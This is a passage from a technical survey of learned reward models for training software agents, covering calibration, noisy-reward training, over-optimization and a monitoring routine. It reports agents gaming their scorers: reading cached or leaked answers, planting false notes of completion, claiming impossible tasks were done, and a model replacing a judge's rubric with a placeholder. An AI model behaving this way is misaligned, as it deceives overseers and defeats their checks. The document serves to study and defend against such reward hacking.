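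An agent in training seldom succeeds exactly half the time. If it succeeds on 10% of 1,000 attempts, ExeVRM would reward about 88 of the 100 successes and 162 of the 900 failures, so only 35% of the rewarded attempts would be real successes. The last column repeats the calculation with ExeVRM's results on agents' attempts alone, where it accepted 77.7% of successes and about 12.6% of failures.

| Agent's success rate | Real successes among rewarded attempts, all test data | Real successes among rewarded attempts, agents' attempts only |
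|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 41% |
| 30% | 68% | 72% |
| 50% | 83% | 86% |

The weak agent also produces many groups with no successes. With eight attempts per task and a 10% success rate on every task, 43% of groups would contain only failures. If ExeVRM's errors were independent, it would accept at least one failure in about 80% of those groups. In roughly a third of all groups, training would therefore reinforce only failed attempts. In practice, an agent's successes cluster on the easier tasks, which makes all-failure groups even more common.

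Training may still improve the agent even when most rewarded attempts are failures. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of training with noisy rewards, the outcome for methods like GRPO depends on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. If the difference is above zero, errors mainly slow the agent's progress, but if it is below zero, training makes the agent worse. ExeVRM's difference is about 0.70, so a success is far more likely to earn a reward than a failure is, and the errors partly cancel over many groups.

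The argument depends on using a single false-positive rate for all failures. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at tasks like the calendar one, 10 succeed, 8 forget the invitation, and 82 fail in other ways. A scorer accepts 88% of the successes, all of the attempts that forget the invitation, and 10% of the other failures. Its overall false-positive rate is still 18%, but it rewards forgetting the invitation more reliably than completing the task. Training will favour that failure over success, so the learned score can keep rising while true success falls. Accepting unfinished tasks was the most common error among the prompted judges that Sun and colleagues tested.

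*Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including false positives. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes replacing the judge used to train a phone agent, which passed an attempt if it met any one of several conditions. The new judge ties each condition to a particular screenshot, requires all of them to hold, and assesses every attempt five times. The trained agent's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%. The report credits the gain to more consistent measurement of the same objective. But requiring all the conditions also makes the judge much stricter, so a lower false-positive rate might explain the gain just as well.

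### Two scorers that selected equally well

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, December 2025) showed that a scorer's performance at selection is a poor predictor of its performance as a training reward. Its scorers, built for agents that fix software issues, read the whole trajectory and the final patch, then output the probability of a "yes" verdict. Two early versions improved best-of-n selection by almost the same amount on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues. As training rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

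| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Training trajectories | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Successes to failures | 2:1 | 1:4 |
| Agents that made the trajectories | The agents to be judged and Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Sources of tasks | Several | One |
| Gain from selection | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| AUC (ranking accuracy) | 0.095 higher than B's | – |
| Calibration error | About a third of B's | – |
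| Reinforcement learning | Improved steadily | Collapsed |

To measure calibration, Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its actual success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\,\text{success rate}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\big|$$

where $n_m$ of the $n$ attempts fall in bin $m$. If attempts scoring around 0.9 succeed only 60% of the time, that bin contributes an error of 0.3, weighted by its share of the attempts. Scorer B often gave low scores to successes and high scores to failures. This can do little harm to selection as long as some success still comes out on top.

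Shum and colleagues link both AUC and calibration to the policy gradient. They argue convincingly that a failure that outscores a success pushes the update in the wrong direction, and the share of such pairs is 1 − AUC. They also derive that a calibrated scorer gives the same expected update as the true outcomes, which is wrong in general. A scorer that gave every attempt the agent's average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but would teach the agent nothing. Halving every score would ruin calibration but leave GRPO's advantages almost unchanged. Ranking attempts correctly within a group therefore seems more basic than calibration, at least for methods that normalise the scores. The experiment can't settle this, because A and B differ in both ranking and calibration.

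### What improved the scores

Shum and colleagues then varied the amount of training data. With fewer than 5,000 trajectories, selection could get worse as the number of attempts grew, since each extra attempt is another chance for a failure to receive an unusually high score. Selection improved up to about 25,000 trajectories and then levelled off. Calibration kept improving, with error falling from 0.481 with 500 examples to about 0.07 with 100,000, so a developer who tracked only best-of-n results would have stopped collecting data too early.

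They also varied the mix of successes and failures while keeping the total fixed. These are the results for attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which resolves 51.6% of the issues on its own:

| Successes to failures in training | AUC | Calibration error | Best-of-32 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 62.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 60.8% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 61.0% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 61.6% |
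| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 60.2% |

The mix of successes and failures in training hardly affects selection but strongly affects calibration. The formula for the best possible classifier predicts this, because a share $\rho$ of successes in training adds $\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$ to every score's log-odds. Shum and colleagues chose a 2:1 ratio of successes to failures for their final model. That probably suits agents that already succeed on half to two-thirds of their attempts, as theirs did, but it is a poor choice for a weak agent. If an agent succeeds only a tenth of the time, and its attempts otherwise resemble the training data, an attempt that such a scorer rates at 50% has about a 5% chance of success.

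Combining trajectories from different agents helped too. For Qwen3-Coder-Flash, calibration error was 0.148 with the agent's own trajectories, 0.113 with Claude's, and 0.033 with both. The whole trajectory also has to fit within the scorer's token limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scorer could score only 12.5% of trajectories, and best-of-32 success for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max was 67.4%. With 256,000 tokens, it could score all of them, and success rose to 74.4%.

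### Unit tests, learned scores and both together

For the main training experiment, Shum and colleagues added the final model's score to a reward from unit tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \text{score} & \text{if the patch passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + \text{score} & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \\ \text{score} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, so a failed patch can never receive a higher reward than a passing one. The scorer can only rank attempts with the same test result and, to a degree, separate unfinished attempts from failed ones. This restriction limits the damage from the scorer's mistakes but still gives the agent something to learn from when every patch fails.

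The agent resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified after training on the combined reward and 51.8% after training on unit tests alone. The difference is 15 issues out of 500. The learned score alone gave faster progress at first but levelled off lower. Shum and colleagues also tested the trained agents on four other benchmarks:

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
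|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Unit tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated scorer | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On these benchmarks, a good learned score was about as useful as unit tests. A scorer trained on only 5,000 trajectories from a single agent was far worse.

All of SWE-RM's labels came from unit tests. Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 attempts, ran the tests on them, and discarded tasks that no attempt had solved. Their results show what a reward needs in order to train an agent, but the study did not test whether a reward learned from demonstrations and constructed failures could meet those needs.

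### Rewarding progress within an attempt

*ProgRM* is closer to the case of a developer who has demonstrations, because it derives its labels from what successful trajectories have in common. It trains agents to use a phone app for WikiHow, a site of how-to articles.

For each task, an algorithm groups similar successful attempts and finds the longest sequence of actions that each group shares in the same order, called a "recipe". It compares every other attempt with the recipe it matches best. A step that matches position $\kappa$ in a recipe of length $L$ gets the progress label $\kappa/L$, and a step that matches nothing keeps the label of the step before it. Suppose the recipe for the calendar task is to open the review, change the date, change the time, add Dana and save. An attempt that does the first three, then opens the settings and stops, gets labels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6.

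A model learns to predict these labels from the instruction, the past actions and the current screen. During the agent's training, the reward for each step is the increase in predicted progress, so the agent is rewarded for useful early steps even if the attempt fails, and gets no reward for a pointless detour.

The training data began with 7,725 attempts by two language models. Constructed examples brought the total to 10,438, of which 4,709 were failures. Some of the failures were mismatched instructions and random walks, but at least about 2,000 must have been real attempts by the models. The table compares agents on 150 test tasks, with success measured by the environment. The outcome model learned from the same attempts but predicted only success or failure.

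| Training | Success | False-positive rate of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successes | 56.0% | – |
| Reward for matching successful actions | 58.0% | – |
| Outcome reward model | 58.7% | 53% |
| Progress model, labels from recipes | 59.3% | 18% |
| Progress model, labels from the environment | 62.0% | 3.5% |

The progress model with recipe labels beat the outcome model by one task and imitation by five. The version in the bottom row did better, but its labels came from milestones that the WikiHow environment reports, and a developer without a checker wouldn't have those milestones. With 50% more training, that version reached 67.3%.

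The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from published counts. Those counts seem to come from the agent trained with each reward model, because the share of real successes matches that agent's success rate in each case. The outcome model's agent succeeded in 58.7% of its attempts, but the model accepted 76% of them. The progress model with recipe labels had a much lower false-positive rate, but its agent performed only slightly better.

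Some of the remaining errors follow from the method. When told to give an article a thumbs-up, agents sometimes gave a thumbs-down, and the reward model could still score the attempt highly because it followed the recipe almost to the end. The recipes also require several successful attempts per task. Most human datasets have only one recording per task, so the whole demonstration becomes the recipe, including any detours.

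### Agents trained on a model's verdicts

In 2026 several groups trained computer-use agents using verdicts from a general model or a specialised judge as the reward. The studies show what errors in the reward an agent can tolerate, although these judges didn't learn from demonstrations and constructed failures.

The simplest design comes from Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, sees only the instruction and the final screenshot, and answers yes or no. They estimated its error rates on separate tasks with known outcomes and corrected the reward accordingly. If the judge rejects a share $e_+$ of successes and accepts a share $e_-$ of failures, a verdict $\tilde{r}$ of 0 or 1 becomes

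$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

This reward averages 1 for successes and 0 for failures. On Windows, the judge rejected 15% of successes and accepted 19% of failures, so an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.23 and a rejected one gets −0.29. The table shows true success on three desktop benchmarks, with a separate agent for each operating system.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld |
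|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected verdicts | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

Even the raw verdicts helped every time, which agrees with the prediction that moderate errors slow learning without reversing it. The benefit of the correction is harder to explain. For one operating system, the correction only scales and shifts the reward, and Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that this makes no difference in expectation to policy-gradient methods. With GRPO it would cancel completely. It should matter more for a single agent trained across all three systems, where the judge's error rates differ, but there it added only 1.4 to 2.0 points. The larger gains in the table may come from a change in the effective update size, or from chance. Fixed error rates also can't correct for a kind of failure that the judge always accepts.

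Wan and colleagues made the most useful comparison. They trained agents with GRPO, using either OSWorld's own checkers or one of three judges to provide the reward, and then used the checkers to measure success on held-out tasks in three kinds of software.

| Reward in training | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checkers | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
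| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

SeekJudge's average lead over the checkers was 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 based on repeated runs. This is surprising because the checkers are the programs that define success. The most likely reason is that each agent had only 12 to 24 training tasks. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the agent trained on the checkers' reward reached 56.2% success on those tasks, compared with 48.9% for the agent trained on SeekJudge's, so the first agent seems to have learned more that was specific to the training tasks. The result might not hold with thousands of tasks. The other two judges did clearly worse than the checkers with Qwen3-VL-8B, so a model's verdicts aren't a safe substitute for checkers in general.

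SeekJudge's reward adds an average of step scores to a score for the whole attempt. In one kind of software, an agent trained on this reward scored 38.8%, compared with 33.6% when trained on the whole-attempt score alone and 35.9% when trained on a yes-or-no reward. Individual runs vary by about 2 points, so these results are only weak evidence that the yes-or-no reward works better than the whole-attempt score alone.

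Some gains are less certain because of how the researchers measured them. *OpAgent* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained web agents on a judge's ratings plus small penalties for steps that accomplished nothing. On 87 tasks from live websites, the average rating rose from 2.01 to 3.56 out of 5, but the same judge supplied both the reward and these ratings. An agent that had learned what the judge rates highly, without getting better at the tasks, would also have scored higher.

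Guo and colleagues' WebArena result is better evidence. The share of tasks solved in at least one of five attempts rose from 27.4% to 38.1%. They trained on the test tasks, though without using the correct answers, so the result is not evidence of how the agent would do on new tasks. The gain was 34 points on the map site and 4 to 9 points on the others. OpAgent's headline figure of 71.6% is for a different system, which combines Gemini 3 Pro with a model trained by imitation.

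Judging every attempt also takes money and time. *OpenWebRL* (2026) reports that a typical training run made 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1, which cost about $545 in total. Its developers then trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts to avoid this expense. In the *ProgRM* experiments, the trained reward models took 0.05 seconds to respond, while a prompted Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 5.7 to 8.5 seconds.

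None of these studies used a scorer trained only on demonstrations and constructed failures. The closest is Choudhury's InversePRM, which beat imitation by 23 points in ALFWorld but kept retraining its reward model on the agent's new attempts.

### Actions the agent never tries

Policy-gradient training can only reinforce actions an agent already sometimes takes. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, isolated this limit with an agent that kept clicking after completing an order. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave a reward of 1 for progress and 0 for acting after completion, and also supplied the correct action, which was to stop. They then measured how often the trained agent stopped on new screens where the judge recommended stopping.

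| Training signal | Agent stops |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Reward only | 0% |
| Imitation of the judge's action | 100% |
| Both | 97% |

The reward steered the agent away from the harmful click, but towards scrolling and other clicks. The agent never stopped on its own, so the reward could not reinforce stopping. This is a good reason to imitate demonstrations before training on a score learned from them, as *ProgRM* does.

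The agent didn't always complete the task after learning the missing action. Sahu and Pandey checked the final results against each site's database. On a copy of LinkedIn, where the agent's only remaining problem was failing to write a note, the repaired agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and the original in 0 of 15. They ran extra attempts there after seeing a promising result, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks. The repair made no difference on two other sites. On one, the agent succeeded in 2 of 5 attempts both before and after the repair, and on the other it never succeeded.

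Sahu and Pandey also repeated their training runs, which few of these studies do. For the least stable correction, clicking a particular filter, five runs of the same method produced success rates from 0% to 86% on new screens. They estimate that with this much variation, a true improvement of 7.7 points would look like a decline in 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons. *ProgRM*'s one-task lead is much smaller than 7.7 points. Scorer B's collapse could also be one bad run, although the poor results from Shum and colleagues' other weak scorer make this less likely. A developer choosing between two rewards should train several agents on each.

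## How agents exploit the score, how it shows and what limits it

A scorer can reward mostly real successes at the start of training and mostly failures by the end, even if the scorer never changes. The run that collapsed under one of Shum and colleagues' scorers was easy to spot, but success can also decline while the learned score keeps improving, which is harder to notice.

### Why training finds the scorer's errors

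Suppose training starts from a policy $\pi_0$ and maximises the average score, minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $\pi_0$. With $\lambda = 1/\beta$, the best policy over whole attempts is

$$\pi_\lambda(\tau \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, e^{\lambda R(x,\tau)}$$

A larger $\lambda$ weakens the penalty and so allows more optimization. The calendar task can illustrate this with invented numbers. At first, 40% of attempts succeed and each scores 2, while nearly all failures score 0. But in one attempt in 1,000, the agent types "Dana invited" into the event's notes without sending an invitation. None of the constructed failures contained such a note, and this attempt scores 6.

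| $\lambda$ | Successes | Failures with the false note | Average learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 63.7% | 1.2% | 1.3 |
| 1 | 74.7% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 48.0% | 48.4% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 11.8% | 87.9% | 5.5 |

Success nearly doubles and then collapses, while the learned score rises throughout. The learned score can't fall, because its rate of change with $\lambda$ equals the variance of the scores, which is never negative. A rising learned score is therefore no evidence that the agent is getting better at its tasks. For the true success rate $p$, the rate of change is

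$$\frac{dp}{d\lambda} = p(1-p)\left(\bar{R}_{\text{success}} - \bar{R}_{\text{failure}}\right)$$

where the two averages are over the current policy's attempts. Success keeps rising as long as real successes outscore failures on average, which stops being true just before $\lambda = 1$ in the example. For yes-or-no scores, this is the condition from *Rate or Fate?* that the true-positive rate must exceed the false-positive rate. But both rates depend on how the agent behaves, so a scorer that met the condition before training may not meet it later. Real training only approximates these formulas.

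A test before training could easily miss the problem, because only one failure in 600 contains the false note. A test with 300 failures has a 61% chance of including no such failure. The problem would also barely affect best-of-n selection, since a set of eight attempts would contain such a failure less than 1% of the time. Developers also can't construct negatives for a trick nobody has seen yet.

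### Success fell while the learned score rose

The clearest example of over-optimization in a language-model agent comes from Choudhury's work in ALFWorld. Choudhury trained a process reward model on 10,000 of the agent's attempts, then trained the agent on the model's scores. After 400 training steps, the agent's true success rate began to fall, eventually dropping from 82% to 70%, while the learned reward on validation data kept rising. If success was measured on ALFWorld's 134 unseen games, the drop is about 16 games, which is unlikely to be chance alone, although the result comes from a single run.

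Two checks that a developer might rely on to detect over-optimization failed here. Scoring held-out tasks did not reveal it, because the same reward model scored them. Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, but the scores from all of them rose. Probably none of the parts contained the behaviour the agent later developed, since they all came from attempts made before this round of training.

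This reward model had outcome labels because ALFWorld reported which attempts succeeded. Over-optimization can therefore happen even when every label is correct. The experiment doesn't measure how much earlier or worse it would be with constructed failures.

In over-optimization, the learned score and true success diverge and stay apart, so a fall in success alone isn't enough to identify it. In another run with 10,000 attempts, success dropped from 64% to 32% and then recovered, which Choudhury attributes to noise in the reward model.

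The evidence is less direct for rewards learned from demonstrations alone. Choudhury gives no matching curve for InversePRM. StepAgent's late decline on WebShop may have come from a weak training signal. The RARO models that learned to fool their critic were answering questions, not operating software.

In a similar case from robotics, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to assemble parts, using a vision-language model's judgments as the reward. Across five runs the reward rose, but the robot never completed the task. The model often signaled success too early, for instance when a robot had picked up an object but not yet put it in place.

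To reduce these errors, Gumbsch and colleagues used three to ten demonstrations to rewrite the model's instructions. They cut each demonstration off at every step, which produced many examples of unfinished work, and kept a new instruction if it improved

$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

A perfect judge scores 1.01 on this measure, but a judge that rejects everything scores 1.00, so the search sometimes got stuck on instructions that never gave a reward. Gumbsch and colleagues restarted the search several times and kept the best result. They report that the rewritten instructions led to better robot policies. The same idea might help with agents that stop early, but a software task can fail in many ways that unfinished demonstrations don't show.

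### Drift, false evidence and interference with grading

An agent can drift into exploiting a score without doing anything that looks deceptive. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trained desktop agents on a prompted judge's verdicts. Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 30 are impossible by design, and the correct response is to say so. For the agent UI-TARS, success on the possible tasks rose from 11.3% to 15.8%, but success on all tasks rose only from 17.7% to 20.2%. Calculated from these figures, the share of impossible tasks that the agent reported as impossible fell from about 90% to 70%.

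Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, or that the judge knew too little about the software to recognise an impossible task. In a smaller experiment with three applications, including impossible tasks in training raised the share of such tasks that the agent handled correctly from 22.1% to 41.3%.

Other failed attempts score high because the record contains persuasive but false evidence of completion, such as an agent's statement that it sent the invitation. Yang and colleagues labeled a set of attempts by hand, tested several versions of their judge on them, and trained a separate agent with each version. The fourth column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

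| What the judge used | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted per 100 real successes | Trained agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots and the agent's statements | 44.3% | 74.5% | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots, four verdicts that must agree | 61.5% | 51.1% | 32 | 27.2% |

When the judge read the agent's statements, it accepted more real successes but also nearly twice as many failures. The agent trained on its verdicts did worst, even though this judge had the highest recall. Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives. However, the differences in the last column are small. Repeated tests of a single agent on all of OSWorld varied by about 1 point, and results on three applications probably vary more.

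An agent can also exploit the grading process, for example by finding stored answers or changing something the grader later reads. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes agents that passed every test case by reading cached answers, although their true pass rate was 68%. The system was optimizing prompts rather than model weights, but both kinds of optimization favour whatever raises the score.

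### What a trajectory leaves out

A reward model that reads only the trajectory is poorly suited to detecting interference with grading. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had people examine 456 trajectories from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks. A method that used evidence from the system that ran the benchmark, such as records of what entered the grading and how it produced the reward, was right 96% of the time about whether an agent had exploited the grading. A detector that read only the transcript was right 36% of the time.

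People found at least one exploit in 69% of the examined trajectories. The set includes exploits that researchers deliberately elicited, so this figure does not estimate how often agents cheat. If the test was a yes-or-no question on the same set, a detector that never reported an exploit would have been right 31% of the time. The transcript detector did little better, so it probably missed most of the exploits.

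Some exploits produce a final result that looks legitimate. On one data-matching task, one agent worked out the answers from the files it was given, another copied leaked answers into the required format, and both received full marks. A reward model that judged only the result could not tell them apart. The exploits also tended to begin midway through a run, after legitimate work, so a reward model that read only the opening steps would miss them too.

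The graders in these benchmarks were mostly programs, not learned scorers, and Hu and colleagues also caution in their survey that checkable rewards can be incomplete or open to gaming. An agent can game a learned score too if it can change what the reward model reads. Developers can reduce this risk by recording screenshots and tool outputs where the agent can't change them, and by inspecting the environment after the attempt.

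Separating the grader from the agent's workspace removes most of the structural weaknesses that Zheng and colleagues catalogued, but two remain. One is a success criterion that doesn't capture what the user wanted. The other is a grading system that awards credit when something breaks.

Wahi describes a language model that was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped giving ratings, so the software recorded a default of 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric. A trajectory reward model can fail in a similar way when a record is too long or its output is unreadable. Leaving those attempts out of training is safer than giving them a default score.

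### Training on the agent's newer attempts

The most direct defence is to retrain the reward model on the agent's current attempts. In Choudhury's main experiments, success rose and then levelled off in each round, which Choudhury again attributes to over-optimization. Retraining on the new policy's attempts let success rise further, until the gains stopped in the third round. Each retraining used new outcome labels from ALFWorld. Without such labels, the developer would have to treat every new attempt as a failure, as InversePRM does, or have people judge some of the attempts.

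In *WebRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 12,200 attempts by several web agents, including their own. Checkers labeled all the attempts. The model received the instruction, the list of actions and the final page, then answered yes or no. Its answers matched human labels on 79.4% of a sample of 100 attempts, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4. At that sample size, the margin of error on each figure is about 8 or 9 points.

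An 8-billion-parameter Llama agent's success rate on WebArena-lite rose from 20.6% to 42.4% over eight phases of training with this scorer. Checkers rather than the scorer measured these results, so the gain is real. A scorer that is wrong a fifth of the time can evidently keep an agent improving for a long time if it was trained on attempts like the ones it scores.

Each phase of WebRL used 500 new tasks, which a language model wrote based on tasks the agent had failed. Qi and colleagues don't describe updating the scorer between phases, so WebRL doesn't test the effect of retraining it. Success rose and later fell on the map site, while it improved on nearly all the others. Qi and colleagues suspect a trade-off between sites, but the agent could also have produced this pattern by exploiting the scorer on map tasks. Only comparing success as judged by the scorer with true success on that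 site would tell the two explanations apart.

### Limits on how far the policy moves

A KL penalty corresponds to staying in the upper rows of the $\lambda$ table. It can keep the agent near behaviour that the scorer has seen, but the learned score doesn't show where to set the limit. A penalty also doesn't guarantee safety, since the success of Choudhury's agent fell from 82% to 70% even with one in place.

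Qi and colleagues tried several strengths of the KL penalty during a single phase. A very weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$) hurt performance, and so did a strong one ($\beta$ of 1 or more) unless the agent also trained on stored earlier attempts. With neither a KL penalty nor stored attempts, the agent fell below its starting level. Qi and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on the newest tasks, so these results may reflect forgetting more than exploitation.

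The formula for the penalty can also matter. A common one gives a gradient proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the old and new probabilities of a token. If training makes a token 1,000 times less likely, this factor is 999, and that one token can dominate an update. Yang and colleagues used a version whose gradient depends on $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi_\theta$, which is 6.9 in the same case. Training became more stable, and the agent's success rate was 27.2% instead of 26.1%.

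Constraining a policy tightly in early training can also make later reward hacking more damaging. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed data at three levels of KL strength, then trained each version further on scores from an ensemble of reward models. The more conservative the first stage was, the more reward hacking damaged the model's results on school mathematics. They link this to the first stage making the model's outputs less varied. The effect may differ for agents.

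Another way to restrain the policy is to mix in information from an older one. Choudhury replaced half of the reward model's training target with an estimate of how much better each action was than the reference policy's usual results. With this change, the unstable run with 10,000 attempts became stable and reached 82%. But the estimate came from 70,000 attempts by the reference policy, so the extra data may explain much of the improvement.

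### Stricter verdicts and penalties for empty behaviour

ZeroGUI collects four verdicts from its judge and gives a reward only if all four are positive. Compared with a single verdict, this cut accepted failures by 40%, but it also cut accepted successes by 17%, lowering recall from 62% to 51%. If the verdicts had been independent, recall would have fallen to about 14%. The judge evidently makes many of the same errors each time, and repeating the question can't remove those.

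Even with unanimous voting, 38% of the attempts that Yang and colleagues' judge accepted were failures. Voting is easy to add and seems to help, but it leaves many errors for an agent to exploit.

Penalties can stop tricks that a developer already knows about. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) rewards a coding agent for completing stages of its work, based partly on a language model's judgment. An agent could meet a requirement to test and retry by running the same test repeatedly, so simple programs check for repeated and pointless commands. These programs can only subtract reward, so the agent can't gain any by satisfying their checks.

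The stage rewards are also small compared with the reward from the final checker. Before any penalties, a step in a failed attempt earns at most −0.8 and a step in a successful attempt earns at least 0.5, so completing every stage can't make a failure more rewarding than a success. A developer without a checker can still use the penalties, but has no trustworthy final result to outweigh the learned scores. The published gains are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the penalties contributed.

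*WebGym* (2026) filters out repetitive actions when training web agents, and tracks how often an action leaves the screen unchanged. These measures catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and would miss the false note about Dana. They could also penalise an agent for refreshing a page that really was slow to load.

### A routine for monitoring training

Stopping at the right time would have saved Choudhury's agent 12 points. Wahi recommends a warning whenever the score on training cases rises and the score on held-out cases doesn't. The warning would be more useful for trajectory reward models if people judged the held-out attempts, because the reward model's errors affect its scores on every task. The rule also needs error bars, because even when nothing has changed, random variation alone would keep the held-out score from rising about half the time.

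Before training, a developer can set aside 100 tasks that neither the agent nor the scorer will train on, along with about 60 impossible ones. Each check then has four steps:

1. The agent attempts each of the 100 possible tasks five times, and the reward model accepts or rejects all 500 attempts.
2. Two people independently judge 50 accepted and 50 rejected attempts, without seeing the scores. The samples should cover as many different tasks as possible.
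3. The agent attempts the impossible tasks, and the developer counts how often the reward model accepts a claim to have completed one.
4. The developer compares the results with those from before training, separately for each site or application where there are enough attempts.

If the reward model accepts a share $a$ of the 500 attempts, and people find that a share $P$ of the accepted sample and $Q$ of the rejected sample succeeded, the estimated success rate is

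$$\hat{p} = aP + (1-a)Q$$

For example, $a = 0.6$, $P = 0.85$ and $Q = 0.2$ give a success rate of 59%, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. Judging 100 randomly chosen attempts would give a margin of about 10 points. Both margins would be somewhat larger if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

The same sample gives the precision $P$, with a margin of about 10 points. If $P$ falls to $Q$, an accepted attempt is no more likely to have succeeded than a rejected one, and further training on the verdicts can't be expected to help. Precision can also give an earlier warning than the success rate. In the example with the false note, if the scorer accepts any attempt that scores above 1, precision falls from 99.8% to 88% while the success rate is still close to its peak.

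With 50 accepted attempts at each check, a fall in precision from 85% to 60% would be statistically significant about four times in five. The margin of error on the difference between two success-rate estimates is about 11 points, so a fall from 82% to 70% would barely exceed it.

The impossible tasks need little human judgment, since any claim to have completed one is false. If the reward model accepts none of 60 such claims, its false-positive rate on them could still be about 5%. If the agent makes only a few false claims, the rate is even less certain.

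At OSReward's labeling speed, judging 100 attempts takes about 78 hours, so most developers would have time for only a few checks. Between checks, they can track the length of attempts, the share of actions that change nothing, and how often the agent reports success. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to do the next check early.

Ten checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 40% chance of producing at least one. So after a warning, it makes sense to pause training and judge another 100 attempts. If the decline is real, the developer can return to the last good version of the agent and retrain the reward model with the newly found failures. The developer then needs to replace any monitoring task that supplied one of those failures, because the reward model has been trained on it.

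The version that looks best also needs a fresh test before release. If ten versions were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 4 points, the highest estimate would be about 6 points too high on average.

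## Choosing between a learned score and other ways of judging

People can judge perhaps a few hundred attempts, but training an agent takes far more. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a desktop agent on 6,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each, which required 96,000 verdicts. A trajectory reward model can judge that many. A developer could also reward actions that match the demonstrated ones, ask a general model to judge the record of each attempt, or have a verifier inspect the environment afterward.

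| Method | Data needed | Cost per judgment | Typical error | How an agent could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score | Successes and constructed failures | One pass of a small model | Misjudging behaviour unlike the training data | Behaviour that the model overrates |
| Action matching | A correct action for each screen | Almost nothing | Rejecting other valid actions | Loose matching rules |
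| Prompted judge | Labeled attempts, to test the prompt | One to dozens of calls to a large model | Accepting unfinished tasks or, with a strict prompt, rejecting successes | False claims and misleading screens |
| Interactive verifier | Labeled attempts, for testing and any training | Model calls plus steps in a live environment | Looking in the wrong place | Planting or altering the evidence |

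Studies that compare all four ways of judging on the same attempts are hard to find, so developers have to rely on studies that compare two or three.

### Rewarding the demonstrated action

Action matching compares the agent's action with the one recorded on the same screen. In *HiconAgent* (2025), the reward for a step is

$$r = r_f + r_t + r_v$$

where $r_f$ is for correct formatting, $r_t$ is 1 if the type of action matches, and $r_v$ depends on the details. For a click, $r_v$ is 1 minus the distance from the recorded position. For typed text, it is 1 if the F1 overlap with the recorded text exceeds 0.5. Suppose the demonstrator typed "Thursday 3 pm" and the agent types "Thursday 4 pm". Two of the three words match, so a word-level F1 is 0.67 and the agent gets full marks for the wrong time.

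*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses a looser rule that accepts clicks within 5% of the screen's width and height and treats any typed text as a match. Neighbouring days in a small date picker can be closer together than that, so the rule could accept a click on Friday when the correct day is Thursday.

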